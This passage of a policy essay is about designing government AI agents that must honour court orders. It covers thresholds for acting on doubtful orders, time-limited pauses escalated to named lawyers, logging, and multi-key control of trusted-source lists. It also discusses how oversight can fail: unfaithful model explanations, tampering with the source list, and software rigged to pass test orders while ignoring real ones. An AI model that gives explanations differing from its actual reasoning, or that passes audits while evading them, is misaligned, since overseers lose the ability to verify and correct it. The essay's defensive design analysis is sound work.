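Pausing can't satisfy an order that requires action. The same arithmetic applies, but *D* becomes the harm from acting on an order that doesn't bind the agency. If restoring one recipient's payments by mistake does 5 units of harm and wrongly withholding them does 50, the threshold for acting is 5/55, or about 9 percent. If releasing a prisoner by mistake does 500 units of harm and holding one for too long does 50, the threshold is about 91 percent. An order with a 65 percent chance of being binding would justify restoring the payments but not releasing the prisoner.

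The agency should not leave the prisoner in jail just because it is less than 91 percent sure that the release order is genuine. If the order is genuine, each day of waiting may breach it, as happened with the man in the Ghaziabad jail. The agent should contact the court about a doubtful release order at once, since the judge's chambers can often settle the question in one call.

When an order sets a deadline, the agent can use the time before it. The Ohio judge gave the agency ten days to restore payments. The agent could check the docket on the first day, refer any remaining doubts to a lawyer on the second, and prepare the payments so that an employee can approve them well before the tenth.

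The system can also look for a way to comply that the agency could reverse. OpenAI advises agents to prefer reversible steps. Paying recipients through the accounts already on file complies with the Ohio judge's command, and the agency could probably recover much of the money if the order turned out to be fake. Sending the money to a new account named in the PDF would be much harder to undo.

### Confirmation, escalation and the log

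A pause needs a time limit, because otherwise a forged order that everyone forgot about could block a lawful action for years. When the limit expires, the agent should pass the decision to a person and keep the pause in place until that person answers. If the agent resumed work instead, it would violate a genuine injunction whenever someone failed to answer an e-mail in time. A limit of one hour might suit a deportation flight, while a benefits office could allow a day.

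Confirmation has to come from a source that didn't get its information from the document in question. In O.C.G.'s case, several court papers repeated one unsupported note. The agent should trace each source to its origin, which for most orders is the docket of the issuing court.

Each doubtful case should go to a named person with a deadline and a deputy. If it goes to a shared mailbox, everyone can assume that somebody else has replied. The deputy is needed because a case can get stuck with one person, as when a release order in Minnesota sat for days with an overloaded lawyer. If the agent pauses 300 cases a day and a lawyer needs ten minutes for each, the agency needs about 50 hours of lawyers' time every day. Without enough time, the lawyers will end up approving whatever the agent suggests. Grouping cases that raise the same question would help, since one ruling on what "Ohio recipient"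 means might settle 200 of them.

The agent should send the lawyer the order itself, the facts it has checked and the question it can't answer. It might withhold its recommendation until she has recorded her own view, because a fluent answer is easy to accept.

A log should record the reason for every pause and every decision to lift one. Participants in the Cambridge workshop wanted records of an agent's reasoning so that people could contest its decisions, but the agency may not be able to obtain the full reasoning. OpenAI warned in the October 2025 Model Spec that developers may not receive the hidden text in which a model works through a problem. A model's later explanation may also differ from what drove its decision. Ordinary software should therefore log each search, its result and the name of anyone who lifts a pause, and store the model's explanation separately.

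### Who controls the list of trusted sources

All of this depends on a list of the dockets, mailboxes and signing keys the agent should trust. Whoever controls the list can keep the agent from learning about an order. An official who wanted the terminations to continue could remove the appeals court's docket, or add a source that falsely reports the injunction as lifted. A law-following agent would offer no protection, because it would check its sources, find no injunction in force and go ahead without seeing any illegal instruction to refuse.

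The simplest arrangement is for the agency to keep the list. Its engineers know the software and can repair a broken connection at night, and its officials already answer to the court for any violation. But the injunction restrains the agency itself, and even an honest official may be tempted to drop a source that keeps raising inconvenient alarms.

One reason to give courts permanent control over an agency's software is that they have no interest in hiding their own orders. The strongest objection is the separation of powers. A judge decides disputes and can order an agency to stop breaking the law, but permanent control would give courts a part in running the executive branch before anyone had shown a violation. Judges do sometimes take over operations as a remedy. In 2006 a federal judge put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver after the state had repeatedly failed to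 fix it, but that was a last resort and applied to one state system. Courts also lack the staff to maintain software at hundreds of agencies, and hackers have breached the courts' own filing system.

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if one trial judge's reading of the law could change the behavior of every law-following government AI agent at once, an eccentric ruling would do far more damage than it does now. They suggest sending disputes about the law that governs these agents to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. They also ask whether Congress can prevent the president's software from following the president's interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see good arguments that it can, but want the case to be "airtight" given the Supreme Court's sympathy for executive power. This question is easier for injunctions, because many people who defend the president's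 right to interpret the law still accept that the government must obey a judgment in its own case.

The company that supplies the model could hold the list instead. It is outside the agency's chain of command, and it already sets rules that its customers can't override. But a private company would then decide which courts' orders the government's software accepts, and voters can't remove its managers. The company would also want to keep its contract, so an agency that disliked its choices could threaten to buy from another supplier.

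Joint control would require several holders to approve a change to the list. Suppose the agency, the courts and the vendor each have a key. Each has a 5 percent chance of misusing it in a given year, and each is unreachable 10 percent of the time. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Approval needed | Chance of a wrongful change in a year | Chance that nobody can change the list at a given hour |
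|---|---|---|
| The agency alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring any two keys is better than relying on the agency alone in both respects. Requiring all three makes abuse very unlikely, but the agency would often be unable to remove a source that hackers had taken over. These comparisons assume that the keyholders decide independently. If the vendor approves whatever its customer asks for, the agency in effect holds two keys, and the chance of abuse returns to at least 5 percent. Requiring the court to be one of the two would prevent that, but it would also give the court a veto. Congress can't easily supply a neutral keyholder, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

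The number of keys required could also depend on the change. One key holder could add a source that can only start a short pause, since a mistake there would do little harm. Removing a source, or adding one that can lift a hold, would require two key holders. An intruder with one stolen key could then cause delays but couldn't resume the terminations.

A more modest arrangement seems the most practical for now. Courts would control the keys that sign their own orders but would have no power over the agency's software. The agency would keep the list, but the court and opposing lawyers would automatically receive notice of every change. If an official removed the appeals court's docket from the list on a Friday night, the recipients' lawyers would know within minutes and could ask the judge to act. Security agencies would object that a public list helps attackers, so the notices might go only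 to those involved in cases with an active injunction.

Courts could also test the system by sending a harmless order to a fictional recipient each day and checking that the agency's software sets a hold. This would reveal a broken connection or a source that somebody had quietly removed. It would not catch an official who programmed the software to respond to the tests and ignore real orders, unless the tests looked exactly like them.
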